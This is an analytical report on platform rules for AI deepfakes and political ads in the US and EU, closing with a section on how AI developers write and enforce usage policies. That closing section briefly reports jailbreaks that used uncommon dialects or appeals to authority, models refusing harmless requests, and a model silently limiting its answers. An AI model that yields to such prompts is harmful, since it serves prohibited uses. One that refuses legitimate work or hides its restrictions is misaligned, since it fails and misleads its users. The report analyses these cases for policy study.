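A narrow rule made some sense because almost every campaign video cuts and rearranges footage, and a ban on all misleading edits would have required Facebook's reviewers to judge ordinary political editing. But the rule depended on how a video was made, which viewers usually can't tell and which has little to do with whether the video deceives them.

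In October 2022 President Biden placed an "I Voted" sticker above his adult granddaughter's chest, at her direction, and kissed her cheek. In May 2023 a Facebook user posted a seven-second clip that looped the moment of contact so that he seemed to be touching her inappropriately. The caption called him a paedophile. Another user reported the post as hate speech, and Meta automatically closed the report without review. After an appeal, a human reviewer left the post up.

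The case went to the Oversight Board, a panel that Meta set up to review its moderation decisions. In 2024 the Board agreed that the clip broke no rule, because its maker had not used AI and it showed Biden doing something rather than saying something. It also thought the looping was too obvious to fool most people. But it called the policy "incoherent" and urged Meta to extend it to audio and to depictions of actions, and to stop distinguishing AI from other editing tools. The Board pointed out that most phones can edit video and that edits made without AI can mislead just as well.

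The Board also advised Meta to label manipulated media instead of removing it, unless the media broke another rule. A mistaken label does less damage than a mistaken removal, so a platform can apply labels more widely, but people still see the fake.

### Disclosure in political ads

By then, Google and Meta had written disclosure rules for political ads. From November 2023, Google required election advertisers to disclose realistic synthetic content that misrepresented people or events. Meta's rule took effect in January 2024 and covered its wider category of political and issue ads. It required advertisers to disclose realistic material that showed a real person saying or doing something they had not, a nonexistent person, or an event that had not happened. Both companies exempted trivial edits such as cropping.

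Meta's rule for ads was already broader than its rule for posts because it covered actions and audio. But neither company banned AI from political ads, so a campaign could run a fake speech by its opponent if it disclosed that the speech was fake and broke no other rule.

In February 2024 twenty companies, including Google, Meta, TikTok, X and OpenAI, signed a voluntary accord on deceptive AI content in that year's elections. They promised to work on detecting this content and on provenance data, which is information attached to or hidden in a file that shows how the file was made. Including both AI developers and platforms was useful because a platform cannot read provenance data that the developer never added. Nobody outside the companies could enforce the accord, however.

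A platform that wants to label AI material can ask the advertiser, read the provenance data, or use software that guesses from the picture or sound whether AI was used. Asking works only with honest advertisers. The AI disclosure rule applied only to political ads, and Facebook had rarely caught undeclared ones, so an advertiser who did not declare an ad as political would probably never be asked about AI.

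Provenance data does not depend on the advertiser's honesty in the same way, but it works only if the AI tool marks the file, the mark survives editing and copying, and the platform reads it and shows a label. A screenshot creates a new file without the original's attached data. Someone who runs an open-weight model can also remove the code that adds the mark.

### What happened when auditors uploaded AI images

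Indicator, a publication that covers digital deception, tested these labels in October 2025. It published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Google and Meta regularly failed to label material from their own AI tools. TikTok labelled videos from its in-app tool but no other AI videos. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the findings and told Indicator that labelling would improve.

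Labelling had improved, except on Instagram, when Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube roughly half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, or 14%. Two years earlier Nick Clegg, then president of global affairs at Instagram's owner, Meta, had stressed the importance of telling people when a photorealistic image was made with AI.

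Many of the failures came from poor coordination between companies. Meta's image generator marked its output with metadata from IPTC, a news industry body, rather than with Content Credentials, the standard that Meta, Google and OpenAI all help to run. Instagram recognised some of these images, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not (IPTC, 2026). By contrast, LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything Indicator had made with OpenAI's tools.

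These audits used images the auditors had made themselves. In *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues also studied posts by real users. They collected 10,722 posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube by searching for terms related to AI and to risks such as election interference. Experts then examined 500 of the posts. The platforms had applied their own AI labels to only 33% of the posts the experts judged to be deepfakes. The deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views.

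The researchers also uploaded material from ten AI tools, and the platforms labelled 61% of the files that carried standard provenance data. This test favours the platforms, because a lot of AI material carries no such data. If half of all AI uploads carried it and platforms labelled 61% of those, labels based on provenance data would reach only about 30% of all AI uploads. The platforms also commonly stripped the data after upload, so a person who downloaded a video and reposted it elsewhere would pass on an unmarked file. A Washington Post test, summarised by the AI Incident Database, had also found that no platform kept the data. Only YouTube indicated that the test video was fake, and users had to click to see the description that said so.

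Still, Rijsbosch and colleagues found that platforms did more of the labelling themselves than in earlier audits. In August 2025, the research group AI Forensics had found that TikTok labelled 1% of the posts from accounts that automatically published AI material, while the accounts' owners labelled 30%.

Incomplete labelling can itself mislead people. Some of the experiments that Rijsbosch and colleagues review found that labels made people more likely to believe misleading AI content that had no label. Wrongly labelling a genuine video as AI-made could also discredit it. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) identified 13 platforms with policies of labelling AI content automatically, but only Pinterest and Vimeo let people appeal if their human-made work was labelled by mistake.

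None of these audits measured disclosure in political ads. One reason, according to Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber's *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026), is that researchers cannot automatically search Meta's and Google's ad libraries for digitally altered ads, so they have to search by hand and end up with small samples. Edelson and colleagues could use the archives to count missing sponsors, but missing AI disclosures are much harder to count.

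Meta may now rely less on advertisers' honesty. *Seven platforms, one rule*, an article on the trade site Compare the Cloud, reports that on 1 June 2026 Meta began scanning every ad on Facebook and Instagram and labelling AI material automatically, with no opt-out for advertisers. The new system needs an independent test, given Instagram's 14% a few months earlier.

### Did company policies protect the 2024 elections?

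Many people had expected deepfakes to disrupt the 2024 elections, and some did appear, including a robocall that used a fake Biden voice to urge people not to vote in a primary. But *Promise and Peril* (Jackson and Harper, 2025) concluded that many of the predicted threats had not appeared in large volumes and that AI had not changed the outcome of any US election. Most of the misuse came from people outside the campaigns.

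Jackson and Harper wrote their report for the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, after 20 interviews with political consultants, AI vendors, technology workers and others between October and December 2024. In a newsletter, CDT (2025) concluded from the interviews that companies' policies had helped to prevent harmful uses of AI, but it added that these norms were already crumbling.

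The interviewees knew the industry well and could describe what had influenced their own decisions. But interviews with 20 people cannot establish how many deepfakes other campaigns would have made without the rules. Some interviewees also sold AI tools to campaigns, which gave them a reason to think well of the industry's safeguards.

The quiet year has other plausible explanations. Campaigns had little time to learn the tools. Travis Ridout, a political scientist who tracks campaign ads, said that campaigns adopt new technology slowly because they worry about ethics and their supporters' reactions (Rogelberg, 2026, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*). Those worries were reasonable, since 95% of likely voters in a 2026 survey said it was unacceptable to make an AI video of an opponent saying something they never said (Greenwood, 2026, *Political Advertisers Have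 Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*).

In a few cases, a company clearly did stop AI-made political content. OpenAI suspended chatbots that imitated two presidential candidates, Dean Phillips and Robert F. Kennedy Jr. But OpenAI's rule could not keep Kennedy's chatbot offline, because his campaign brought it back using another company's model.

Researchers would need a comparison group to show that the policies made a general difference. Gueorguieva and colleagues used one to study state laws on AI in elections. They compared the change in candidates' AI use after a state's law took effect with the change over the same period in states without such a law. Suppose AI images rose from 4% to 8% of candidates' posts in states with a new law and from 4% to 10% elsewhere. The law would be associated with a reduction of two percentage points, even though AI use had doubled in the states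 that adopted it.

This method is hard to apply to Meta's and Google's rules because each took effect nationwide at once. Researchers could instead compare versions of the same ad. If a campaign added an AI notice to the Facebook version but not the television version, Meta's rule would be the likely reason. Meta could also publish how many political ads it has rejected for lacking an AI disclosure.

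### AI ads in the 2026 midterms

The 2026 midterms were a rough test of the platforms' disclosure rules, which stayed in place while AI tools became much better. The Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that Ridout helps direct, had found less than $50,000 of spending on AI-made ads in the 2024 campaigns. The group's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) gave its first count for 2026, nearly $20 million by late May. Its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) updated the figures in September, and Greenwood reported the next update in October.

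| Count published in 2026 | AI-made ads | Spending on them | Ads with no AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 33 | $19.7 million | 52% |
| 4 September | 164 | Just under $80 million | 69% |
| 15 October | 220 | Over $137 million | 73% |

The October total was more than 2,700 times the 2024 figure, though only a little over 1% of all midterm ad spending. Some of the increase may reflect a more careful search, because the project began tracking AI ads systematically in 2026, but that is unlikely to explain most of such a large change.

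Campaigns used AI in 2026 even though the disclosure rules were still in place, which weakens the case that those rules kept AI out of political ads in 2024. A narrower version of CDT's explanation could still be right, because the policies aimed to prevent deception rather than all use of AI, and the norms around them may have weakened since 2024.

The apparent fall in disclosure is less certain. In May the project relied mainly on news reports and searches for AI disclaimers, a method that finds disclosed ads more easily than undisclosed ones. Its staff later began flagging ads that looked AI-made, which would have raised the undisclosed share even if advertisers had changed nothing.

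The 73% figure is also not a failure rate for the platforms, because the project's total combines broadcast television, connected TV (streaming on a television set) and online ads without separate figures for each. Meta's rules do not apply to an ad that a campaign buys from a local television station. Separating television from online ads would not fully isolate the ads that platforms control, because connected TV includes the YouTube app, where Google's rules apply. Some of the undisclosed ads may also have complied with every platform's rules, since the project counts any detectable use of AI, including an AI-generated handshake used in place of stock footage.

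Disclosures also vary in form. An ad from Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Texas, showed his opponent James Talarico at a desk, rewriting the Book of Genesis to make God nonbinary. According to *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (Dale Leal, 2026), Talarico had made the quoted remarks, but the scene was invented. A notice that AI had generated some of the video appeared only after 20 seconds. The project would count this ad as disclosed, though anyone who stopped watching before then would have missed the notice. Ridout told Rogelberg that misinformation in an ad may influence voters even when they recognise the ad as AI-made.

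The disclosure rules for ads do not cover unpaid posts. Gueorguieva and colleagues collected 104,098 images that candidates had posted on X in the 2023 to 2025 elections and used an AI model to detect AI-generated images, which flagged 6.1% of them. They then checked 505 posts with flagged images and found no disclosure by the candidate or X on any of them.

That result probably overstates the problem. In a test on 340 images, half of which an earlier study had classed as AI-made, the model flagged about a tenth of the other half. It must have wrongly flagged a smaller share of the candidates' images, since it flagged only 6.1% of them in total, but many of those 505 flagged images could still have been genuine photographs that needed no label. X also had no specific AI labelling system for most or all of this period, so the study shows what candidates did without one. By the time of Rijsbosch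 and colleagues' 2026 audit, X was labelling some AI posts automatically.

### Meta ends fact-checking in the United States

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would stop using outside fact-checkers in the United States. It replaced them with Community Notes, which users write and rate. A similar system on X catches some AI material. One study that Rijsbosch and colleagues cite examined five years of X posts with notes. It found that 11% of the notes referred to AI-generated content, compared with 1% of the posts' own captions.

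Meta already exempted politicians' own claims from fact-checking. The main limit on this exemption was Meta's promise to reject politicians' ads that reused debunked material. The exemption remained after Meta dropped its American fact-checkers, but the company no longer had newly debunked American material to check those ads against.

In August 2026, 18 members of Congress wrote to Mark Zuckerberg about these changes, according to Congressman Kevin Mullin's *Lawmakers Raise Concerns Around Social Media Deepfakes, Meta’s Rollback of Election Safeguards* (2026). They called Meta's approach to the midterms "inadequate" and objected to reports that it had moved more of its integrity reviews from people to AI. They asked how Meta's staffing and budget for election work compared with 2020 and 2024, and what rules it applied to AI-made political posts that were not ads.

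The letter had no legal force, and its claim that Meta's changes left voters more exposed is hard to test without the figures the members of Congress requested. They had to ask for those figures less than three months before an election, which shows how little Meta was required to disclose about its enforcement.

### Public rules on election deepfakes

The federal government left most of this area to the companies. In 2024 the FEC declined to write a rule for AI in political ads, saying that its existing ban on fraudulent misrepresentation, which stops a campaign from posing as its opponent, applied whatever technology the campaign used. Sridhar (2026) observes in *The AI Election Ad Surge* that this left no general federal duty to tell voters that an ad contained AI material, and argues for industry self-regulation as a supplement to the law.

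States moved faster, and by mid-2026 about 30 had laws on election deepfakes, although published counts differ slightly. Most require a label. California requires political committees to use the wording "Ad generated or substantially altered using artificial intelligence," as quoted in WashU Law's *Political Media*. Minnesota and Texas instead prohibit certain deepfakes for a set period before an election, and Maryland bans them all year, according to Axios' *AI deepfakes test Oregon election law* (2026).

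These laws can cover television ads, which platforms' rules do not reach, but nearly all apply only to "materially deceptive" content, and most apply only in the last 30 to 120 days before an election. Courts have also struck down laws in California and Hawaii under the First Amendment, which does not bind companies such as Meta.

Enforcement has barely begun. Oregon passed its disclosure law in 2024, and the law's first test came in 2026. OPB (2026) reported in July that the state was investigating AI videos Jonathan Lockwood had posted during his campaign for Congress. He had lost the Republican primary in May, so even a successful case would come too late for the voters who had seen the videos.

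Gueorguieva and colleagues found no overall association between state laws and how much AI content candidates produced. Federal candidates used modestly less AI content in states where a law was in force, but the researchers caution that this does not show the laws caused the difference. Their measure includes harmless uses, such as an AI-written biography on a campaign website, so a law could have prevented some deceptive videos without noticeably reducing the total.

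## 2021 to 2026: the European law on political ads and the platforms' withdrawal

In the European Union, Google and Meta first disclosed information about political ads under their own policies and a voluntary code. A law proposed in 2021 made much of that disclosure compulsory from October 2025. Both companies stopped selling political ads in the EU shortly before the law applied.

### The voluntary code

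Google and Meta had signed the EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation. Ten of the 44 commitments in its 2022 version dealt with political and issue ads. The signatories promised to adopt a common definition of these ads, tell users why they were seeing one, and keep searchable archives. In July 2025 the code became a Code of Conduct under the Digital Services Act, which made the commitments subject to audit.

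*A Cross-Country Analysis of Electoral Advertising on Meta and Google* (Meyer, 2025) examined what the two companies disclosed about political ads in the 2024 European Parliament elections. Meyer worked with teams from the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), an EU-funded network of researchers and fact-checkers. They chose up to six ads per party in 15 countries, looked them up in the companies' archives, and compared each entry with 19 disclosures that the coming law would require. Meta fully provided nine of the 19, and Google provided seven.

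The researchers could not assess three of the 19, partly because the archives did not link to the original ads. Of the other 16, Meta provided nine in full and four in part, while Google provided seven in full and five in part. Neither company disclosed whether an advertiser's money came from outside the EU, which is surprising because foreign interference had prompted these archives.

The companies had not adopted a common definition of political ads either. Google's still left out social issues, which Meta's covered. In August 2025, when Meyer's team tried to recheck its results, Meta's Ad Library no longer showed how advertisers had targeted their ads.

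### What the law requires

The European Union adopted Regulation 2024/900 on political advertising in March 2024. An ad counts as political if it comes from a party, candidate, officeholder or other political actor, unless it is purely private or purely commercial. An ad from anyone else counts if it is "liable and designed to influence" an election, a referendum, voting behaviour or the making of a law, at any level from a town council to the EU. An energy company's ad for clean power would probably count if it urged a council to relax its planning rules, but not if it only sold electricity.

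Advertisers must truthfully declare whether an ad is political, and the company selling the space must get obvious errors corrected. The ad's label must name the sponsor and whoever ultimately controls it. A longer notice discloses the amount spent, whether the money was public or private, and whether it came from outside the EU. The largest platforms must keep all this in a public archive for seven years. Much of this resembles what Facebook had done since 2018, but Facebook never had to find out who controlled a sponsor or where the sponsor's money came from.

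The rules on personal data were a bigger change. A platform may use personal data to target or deliver a political ad only if it meets all of these conditions:

- It collected the data from the person who will see the ad.
- That person has given explicit consent, separately, for political advertising.
- It does not profile people using sensitive data, such as their political opinions, religion or ethnic origin.

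The conditions cover ad delivery as well as targeting, so a campaign could not avoid them by targeting everyone in a district and letting Meta's software find the most receptive voters. If a district had 60,000 Facebook users and 10% of them consented, the software could choose among those 6,000 people. Meta would need a way to show ads to the other 54,000 without using their data.

National authorities enforce most of the law. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide turnover, as under the Digital Services Act.

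### Did the companies' reasons hold up?

Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop carrying political ads in the EU, and it did so on 22 September 2025. Kroeber-Riel (2024) wrote in *An update on political advertising in the European Union* that the law's definition of political advertising was too broad for Google to identify the ads reliably. She added that there was no reliable data covering local elections in all 27 countries, and that technical guidance might arrive only months before the deadline.

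She was right about the guidance, since the law gave the European Commission until 10 July 2025 to settle the format of the labels and notices, three months before companies had to use them. The complaint about local elections is also fair. The law expects governments to publish election dates, but Google would need lists of candidates too. The broad definition is a weaker reason for leaving because, as Meyer pointed out, Google has to identify the same ads to refuse them.

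Meta already defined political ads broadly, so it had less reason to object to the breadth of the law's definition. In *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (July 2025), Meta objected mainly to the limits on targeting and delivery. It said it faced an "impossible choice" between ending these ads in the EU and offering a product that didn't work for advertisers or users and might still break the law. The ban began on 6 October and applied only in the EU and associated territories, according to *Prohibiting Ads About Social Issues, Elections or Politics* (Sours, 2025).

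The text of the law supports Meta's objection. *How (and why) to fix political ads in the EU*, by Who Targets Me, a group that tracks online political ads, argued that Meta could not guarantee that its ad software did not use sensitive data. The group thought Meta was broadly content with the rules on transparency and identity checks. It still called the company "slippery and cowardly", because Nick Clegg had said that Meta welcomed regulation and Meta then announced its exit late on a Friday, 75 days before the deadline.

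Meta could have offered political ads with less precise targeting. Meyer found that 91 of the 114 parties in her study ran ads aimed at all ages, and 82 ran ads aimed at all genders. The most common form of narrower targeting was by city, postcode or region. But she examined only a few ads per party, and Meta's delivery software still selected who saw the ads aimed at everyone.

The risk of a fine is harder to assess. The regulation normally gives the lead in enforcement to the country where a company has its main EU establishment, which is Ireland for both Google and Meta. Who Targets Me's *Meta and Google's Ad Ban Upends Political Campaigning in Europe* (2025) therefore overstates the danger when it asks what company lawyer would risk a Lithuanian or Latvian regulator demanding billions of euros over mislabelled ads. Three months earlier, the group itself had dismissed the idea of a giant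 fine.

But even a small risk could outweigh what the companies earned from these ads. The parties in Meyer's study spent €5.3 million on Meta's platforms in the two months before the 2024 vote, which is about 0.003% of Meta's revenue for that year. Campaigners and charities also bought ads, but Meta could clearly afford to stop selling them.

### Enforcing a ban in Hungary

A platform that bans political ads still has to find them. Earlier audits had estimated that Meta acted on fewer than one in ten undeclared political ads in the EU, and the ban relied on the same kind of detection. The ban also removed the honest advertisers, whose declarations had been the main way of identifying political ads. Suppose 100 political ads run in a week, 95 of them declared, and the platform catches one of the other five. Voters see 96 labelled ads and four unlabelled ones. Under a ban, the 95 declared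 ads disappear, but the same four can still run without labels.

Hungary's parliamentary election on 12 April 2026 became the best-documented test of the bans. In the first nine months of 2025, the government, the ruling party Fidesz and their allies had paid for 87% of the €10.6 million spent on political ads on Google and Meta in Hungary. Hunyadi, Krekó and colleagues, who work with the Budapest think tank Political Capital, found in *The Houdini Ads* (2025) that most of these ads disappeared after the bans. EDMO's *The Endgame for Hungary* (2026) reported a clear fall in political ads compared with earlier elections.

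The ads that remained could still reach a large audience. The National Resistance Movement, a pro-government group, launched 76 ads for eight AI-generated videos between 10 October and early December 2025. One video showed the opposition leader, Péter Magyar, in a straitjacket. Another was a cartoon in which a fox warned animals about a property tax. The animals lived by the river Tisza, an allusion to Magyar's party, TISZA.

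Meta removed 47 of the 76 ads, but 18 of those had already run for at least a week. The most popular video received 28 million views in a country of fewer than 10 million people, while a similar video that the group did not advertise received 28,000. Meta's decisions were also inconsistent. The group ran one video in 30 versions that differed only in their target audience, and Meta classified 21 as political and nine as non-political.

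The Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties), a Berlin-based rights group, followed the campaign in three reports titled *Hungary’s Online Political Advertising Market in Transition* (Liberties 2025, March 2026 and April 2026). They relied heavily on Political Capital's counts and on reporting by Hungarian journalists. The table combines their figures with one from *The Enforcement Gap*, by Voltsichina, Molnár and colleagues.

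| Advertiser | Period | Ads | Share Meta classed as political |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three pages promoting the justice minister | October 2025 to January 2026 | 1,257 | 4% |
| 20 Fidesz-affiliated pages | 1 January to 11 February 2026 | 456 | 31% by 13 February, 71% by 16 February |
| National Resistance Movement | October 2025 to March 2026 | 183 | 84% |
| "Kutyakalandok" page | 20 February to 10 April 2026 | 121 | 100% |

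The researchers chose pages they already suspected, so these percentages don't measure the miss rate for Hungary as a whole. The three pages promoting the minister posed as lifestyle and local news outlets, so some of their ads may not have been political. The jump from 31% to 71% in three days came within a week of *Despite Meta’s ban, Fidesz candidates successfully posted 162 political ads on Facebook* (2026), an article by the Hungarian fact-checking site Lakmusz. The publicity may have prompted Meta to look again.

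Meta identified all 121 ads on the Kutyakalandok page as political, yet the campaign ran almost without interruption for 50 days. Each time an ad ended, the page's operators published the same video as a new ad, in 96% of cases on the same day or the next. Because Meta removed individual ads but did not stop the page from buying more, detecting every ad did little to stop the campaign. Facebook had dealt with repeat offenders this way since 2018.

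Many Hungarian candidates had passed Meta's identity check before the ban, so Meta could more simply have blocked their accounts from buying ads. Liberties noticed that the English version of Meta's policy covers any ad by a candidate, while the Hungarian version can be read as covering only ads meant to influence an election. The difference may just be a loose translation, but Meta's decisions were closer to the narrower Hungarian wording.

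Advertisers could still avoid the identity check for political ads by not declaring their ads as political. On 30 March 2026 someone created a Facebook profile under the name "Spingler Károly", using a photograph of a Russian businessman. The profile then ran at least 34 ads supporting the government or attacking TISZA. According to Liberties, the ads cost about €5,000 and reached at least 6.8 million users before Meta removed many of them.

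There is less evidence about Google. Political Capital reported 15 ads to Google that were almost identical to ones Meta had removed, and Google took down none of them. Meta responded to reports in less than a day on average. Outsiders cannot tell how many political ads ran on YouTube, because Google deletes banned ads from its public archive and does not let people search the archive by keyword.

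### Who gained and who lost

Liberties concluded that the bans had not reduced online attempts to influence voters, because campaigns had turned to fake accounts, influencers and undeclared ads. Paid advertising could still have fallen sharply. Nobody can compare total spending before and after the bans, since Meta publishes spending only for ads it has classed as political.

Evidence on reach suggests the ads were hard to replace. Fidesz organised supporters into online groups to like and share its posts, but Political Capital's *Political campaigning on social media in the “post-reality” and post-advertisement era* (2026) found that the groups had only a modest effect. TISZA candidates' posts attracted twice as many reactions without advertising, and TISZA won the election. According to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026), journalists at Lakmusz thought the end of political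 ads had been a net benefit. The bans cannot be shown to have affected the result, but they removed most of the paid reach, nearly all of which Fidesz's side had bought.

In Germany, the far-right AfD lost less advertising than some of its rivals when the platforms withdrew. Who Targets Me's *The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU’s political ad regulation* (2026) reported that the AfD had accounted for only 2.75% of political ad spending on the major platforms before the 2025 federal election, while the Greens had spent about ten times as much. The group argued that the disappearance of ads probably helped shape the September 2026 election in Saxony-Anhalt. Its spending figures show which parties lost a campaign tool, but they don't measure how many votes those parties lost as a result.

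Small parties had also depended on these ads. Volt, a pro-European party, spent €516,000 in Germany before the 2024 European vote, more than any other German party in Meyer's study. A local candidate might previously have spent a few hundred euros on ads to reach a single district, but has little control over who sees an unpaid post. No study has measured how the platforms' withdrawal affected small parties' results.

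Charities suffered less than Who Targets Me had predicted. In July 2025 the group expected Meta to cut off fundraising by Médecins Sans Frontières and UNICEF, but in October it reported that some fundraising ads were still running and that enforcement was patchy. The law does not cover donation appeals unless they are designed to influence a vote or legislation. Meta's wider ban also covers social issues such as health and immigration, so Meta's own policy caused some of the harm to charities.

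### The loss of Google's archive

Google also closed its archive of past political ads in the EU. By 1 October 2025, seven years of ads were inaccessible, according to Cnam's *Publicités politiques* (2025), a presentation from a French public university. The Digital Services Act requires large platforms to keep ads for only one year after they last ran, and the new law's requirement to keep them for seven years did not yet apply.

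Political Capital found that Google had relabelled 60% to 70% of the major Hungarian parties' ads from the past year in its general archive, moving them into categories such as "Home & Garden". Hunyadi and colleagues could not determine whether this was deliberate or a software error. Liberties confirmed that the archive also gave 22 September as the end date for ads that journalists had seen running after that day. With these labels and dates, anyone using the archive would undercount past political ads and overestimate how well the ban had worked.

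Meta kept more of its political ad record public than Google did. Its library still shows the content of ads that ended before its ban, but for ads that Meta removed just after the ban began, it shows the spending and targeting without the ad itself. Under the new law, a platform that takes down a political ad for breaking its own rules must still keep the required information about that ad available for seven years. Google's practice of deleting such ads from public view is hard to reconcile with that requirement.

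### Enforcement of the law itself

According to Kész's *Gloomy times ahead for European political advertising*, Hungary had voted against the regulation. In January 2026 a media policy group published the Hungarian justice ministry's reply to questions about which authority would enforce the regulation and what the penalties would be. The ministry said it "does not process data" on these matters. Bence Tuzson, the head of that ministry, was the candidate promoted by the three pages with 1,257 ads.

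Hungary still had no enforcement authority when the campaign ended. That mainly protected advertisers, who were legally required to declare their ads, because Ireland would normally lead enforcement against Meta and Google. The Commission can also act against the platforms under the Digital Services Act. In its non-binding 2024 election guidelines, it says that platforms that ban political ads should enforce the ban.

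The EU was also late with its planned central archive of online political ads. It opened only a pilot version, for voluntary use, on 12 October 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU political ad repository targets transparency after regulation takes effect* (2026). By then the law had applied for a year, and the two companies with the most ads to contribute had left the market.

### Did the law fail, or did the companies?

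Who Targets Me blames the law for going beyond transparency, and argues that a regulation limited to labels, archives and identity checks would have kept the platforms in the market. The Hungarian evidence supports part of this argument, because advertisers who obeyed the rules lost a lawful channel for their ads while others kept running ads without labels. The group proposes leniency for platforms that accept political ads and make an honest effort to label them, and large penalties for platforms that ban the ads but let them through.

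Sifaoui (2025), in *Political Advertising After the TTPA*, puts more weight on how the companies' systems work. She argues that the companies built their ad software to optimise results rather than to keep records a regulator could inspect, so leaving was rational once mistakes carried legal penalties. On this view, they offered transparency as long as they could decide how much to provide. She also found that several other platforms had quietly tightened their political ad rules as the law approached.

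Canada offers a partial test of the two explanations, because its 2019 rules required platforms to keep a public registry of election ads but did not restrict targeting. Google stopped accepting those ads, which fits Sifaoui's explanation better. Facebook kept accepting them and built the registry, and Meta stopped running political ads in the EU when the law also restricted its use of personal data, which fits Who Targets Me's explanation better. But Meta's objection to those restrictions does not explain why its Ad Library stopped showing targeting data two months before the ban.

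The Commission is now reconsidering how the law works in practice. On 4 November 2026 it held a meeting to discuss making the rules clearer and easier to follow, according to the European Commission's *Implementation dialogue on the application of the Political Advertising Regulation* (2026). If the EU relaxed the limits on personal data but kept the disclosure rules, Meta's response would show how much those limits had mattered in its decision to withdraw.

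## What AI developers' usage policies say and how they are enforced, from 2019

OpenAI at first controlled who could get its models, and only later relied on published rules for their use. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a model that could write fairly convincing text, but released only a small version because it feared people would use the full one for fake news, impersonation and spam. It then released larger versions in stages, ending with the full model that November, by which time it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI could not control what people did with GPT-2 once they had downloaded it, so the delay was its main safeguard.

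OpenAI kept the next model, GPT-3, on its own servers. From 2020 customers sent requests to it over the internet, and a developer who wanted to launch an app built on GPT-3 first had to describe the app to OpenAI, which could refuse. OpenAI dropped this review in March 2023, explaining that its automated monitoring had improved. Most customers can now accept the usage policy and start immediately, and OpenAI looks for violations afterwards. Facebook had made the opposite change for political advertisers in 2018, when it added a check before their ads could run.

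### What the policies prohibit

*Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) is the fullest comparison of these policies, covering 30 developers as of April 2024. Developers make a usage policy legally binding by including it in their terms of service or, for many open-weight models, in the licence. The policy governs the user, and developers have separate rules for how the model behaves. A rude answer from a model trained to be polite therefore doesn't mean the user has broken the usage policy.

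Klyman found 127 distinct restrictions across 30 policies. Anthropic's policy contained 69 of them, OpenAI's 46, and that of the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates six. All 30 policies prohibited illegal content. Misinformation was among the most common specific bans. It appeared in 26 policies, while 21 specifically banned child sexual abuse and other harm to children. Klyman took this as a sign that some developers worry more about politics and their reputations than about harm or legal liability. The evidence for that is thin, because a general ban on illegal content already covers images of child abuse.

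Developers disagreed more about lawful uses. Nine of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Midjourney, restricted political uses such as campaigning and lobbying, but Amazon, Google and Meta did not. Eight restricted medical advice and seven restricted content related to weapons.

A policy with a high count is not necessarily strict. Klyman counted only the restrictions that a policy spelled out, so a broad ban counts once but could count ten times if the policy split it into ten examples.

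Some of the restrictions protect the developer's business. Of the 30 developers, 22 prohibited customers from training other models on their model's output or from using it to build a competing service.

Developers write the policies without input from users and can change them whenever they like. In January 2024 OpenAI deleted a line that prohibited "military and warfare" uses, as The Intercept first reported. The new version still prohibited harming people and gave developing or using weapons as an example. Designing a missile with ChatGPT would therefore still break the policy, but summarising an army's maintenance records would no longer break a specific rule. OpenAI said it wanted principles that were easy to remember and apply, and that some national security work fitted its mission.

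OpenAI's edit replaced detailed rules with broad standards, which left the company more room to decide which military customers were acceptable. Facebook had made the opposite change a decade and a half earlier so that different reviewers would reach the same answer.

### From refusal to suspension

Enforcement starts before anyone uses the model. Developers remove some prohibited material from the training data, then train the model to refuse requests for it. The model may still answer a request it should refuse, or refuse a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. Anthropic tests for both errors. According to the *Anthropic Transparency Report*, which the Stanford University research centre CRFM based on the company's published documents, Claude Opus 4 gave a harmless response to 98.76% of prohibited requests in a 2025 test with extra safeguards switched on. At that rate, 10,000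 such requests would produce 124 harmful answers. The test used single requests, whereas a determined user can rephrase a request many times.

Outsiders can test refusals fairly easily, because anyone with an account can submit a prohibited request and see whether the model refuses. Researchers cited by Klyman got models to break their developers' policies by writing prompts in uncommon dialects or appealing to authority.

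The next step is an automated check on each request and answer. Anthropic uses classifiers, which are models that sort text into categories, to look for violations in both. It can then block the answer or alter the prompt so that Claude responds more safely. Classifiers often lack the context to judge a request, because a toxicologist and a poisoner, for example, may ask about the same dose in the same words.

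These checks can also be invisible to the user. Within a day of Claude Fable 5's release in June 2026, users were complaining that Anthropic's new model limited AI researchers and developers without telling them (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic accused of ‘secret sabotage’ as Claude Fable 5 silently limits capabilities*). Someone who got a poor answer could not tell whether the model was unable to do better or Anthropic had restricted it. Researchers testing Fable 5's abilities at the time could have underestimated them.

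Anthropic apologised and made the restrictions visible. *AI safety controls become transparent*, in the trade publication it-daily, reported that the web version would now openly switch to a weaker model, Opus 4.8, and that software connected directly to Claude would receive an error message explaining the refusal. The restrictions stayed in place, and a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that they did not affect the vast majority of coding and machine-learning work. The company said it imposed them because its terms forbid customers to build competing AI systems and because it did not want Claude to help foreign adversaries improve their chips. The first reason is commercial and the second is a matter of public policy, but a user whose request fails may have trouble telling which applies.

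Some violations become apparent only over many requests, as when a customer asks for 10,000 versions of a campaign email aimed at different groups of voters. Developers therefore review accounts as well as individual requests, and can restrict or ban an account. A mistaken ban harms a customer more than a mistaken refusal, because the customer loses all access. Mistaken bans can also deter people who are looking for flaws in the models. A study that Klyman cites found that none of seven major developers fully exempted researchers from its usage policy, and more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking companies not to punish such work.

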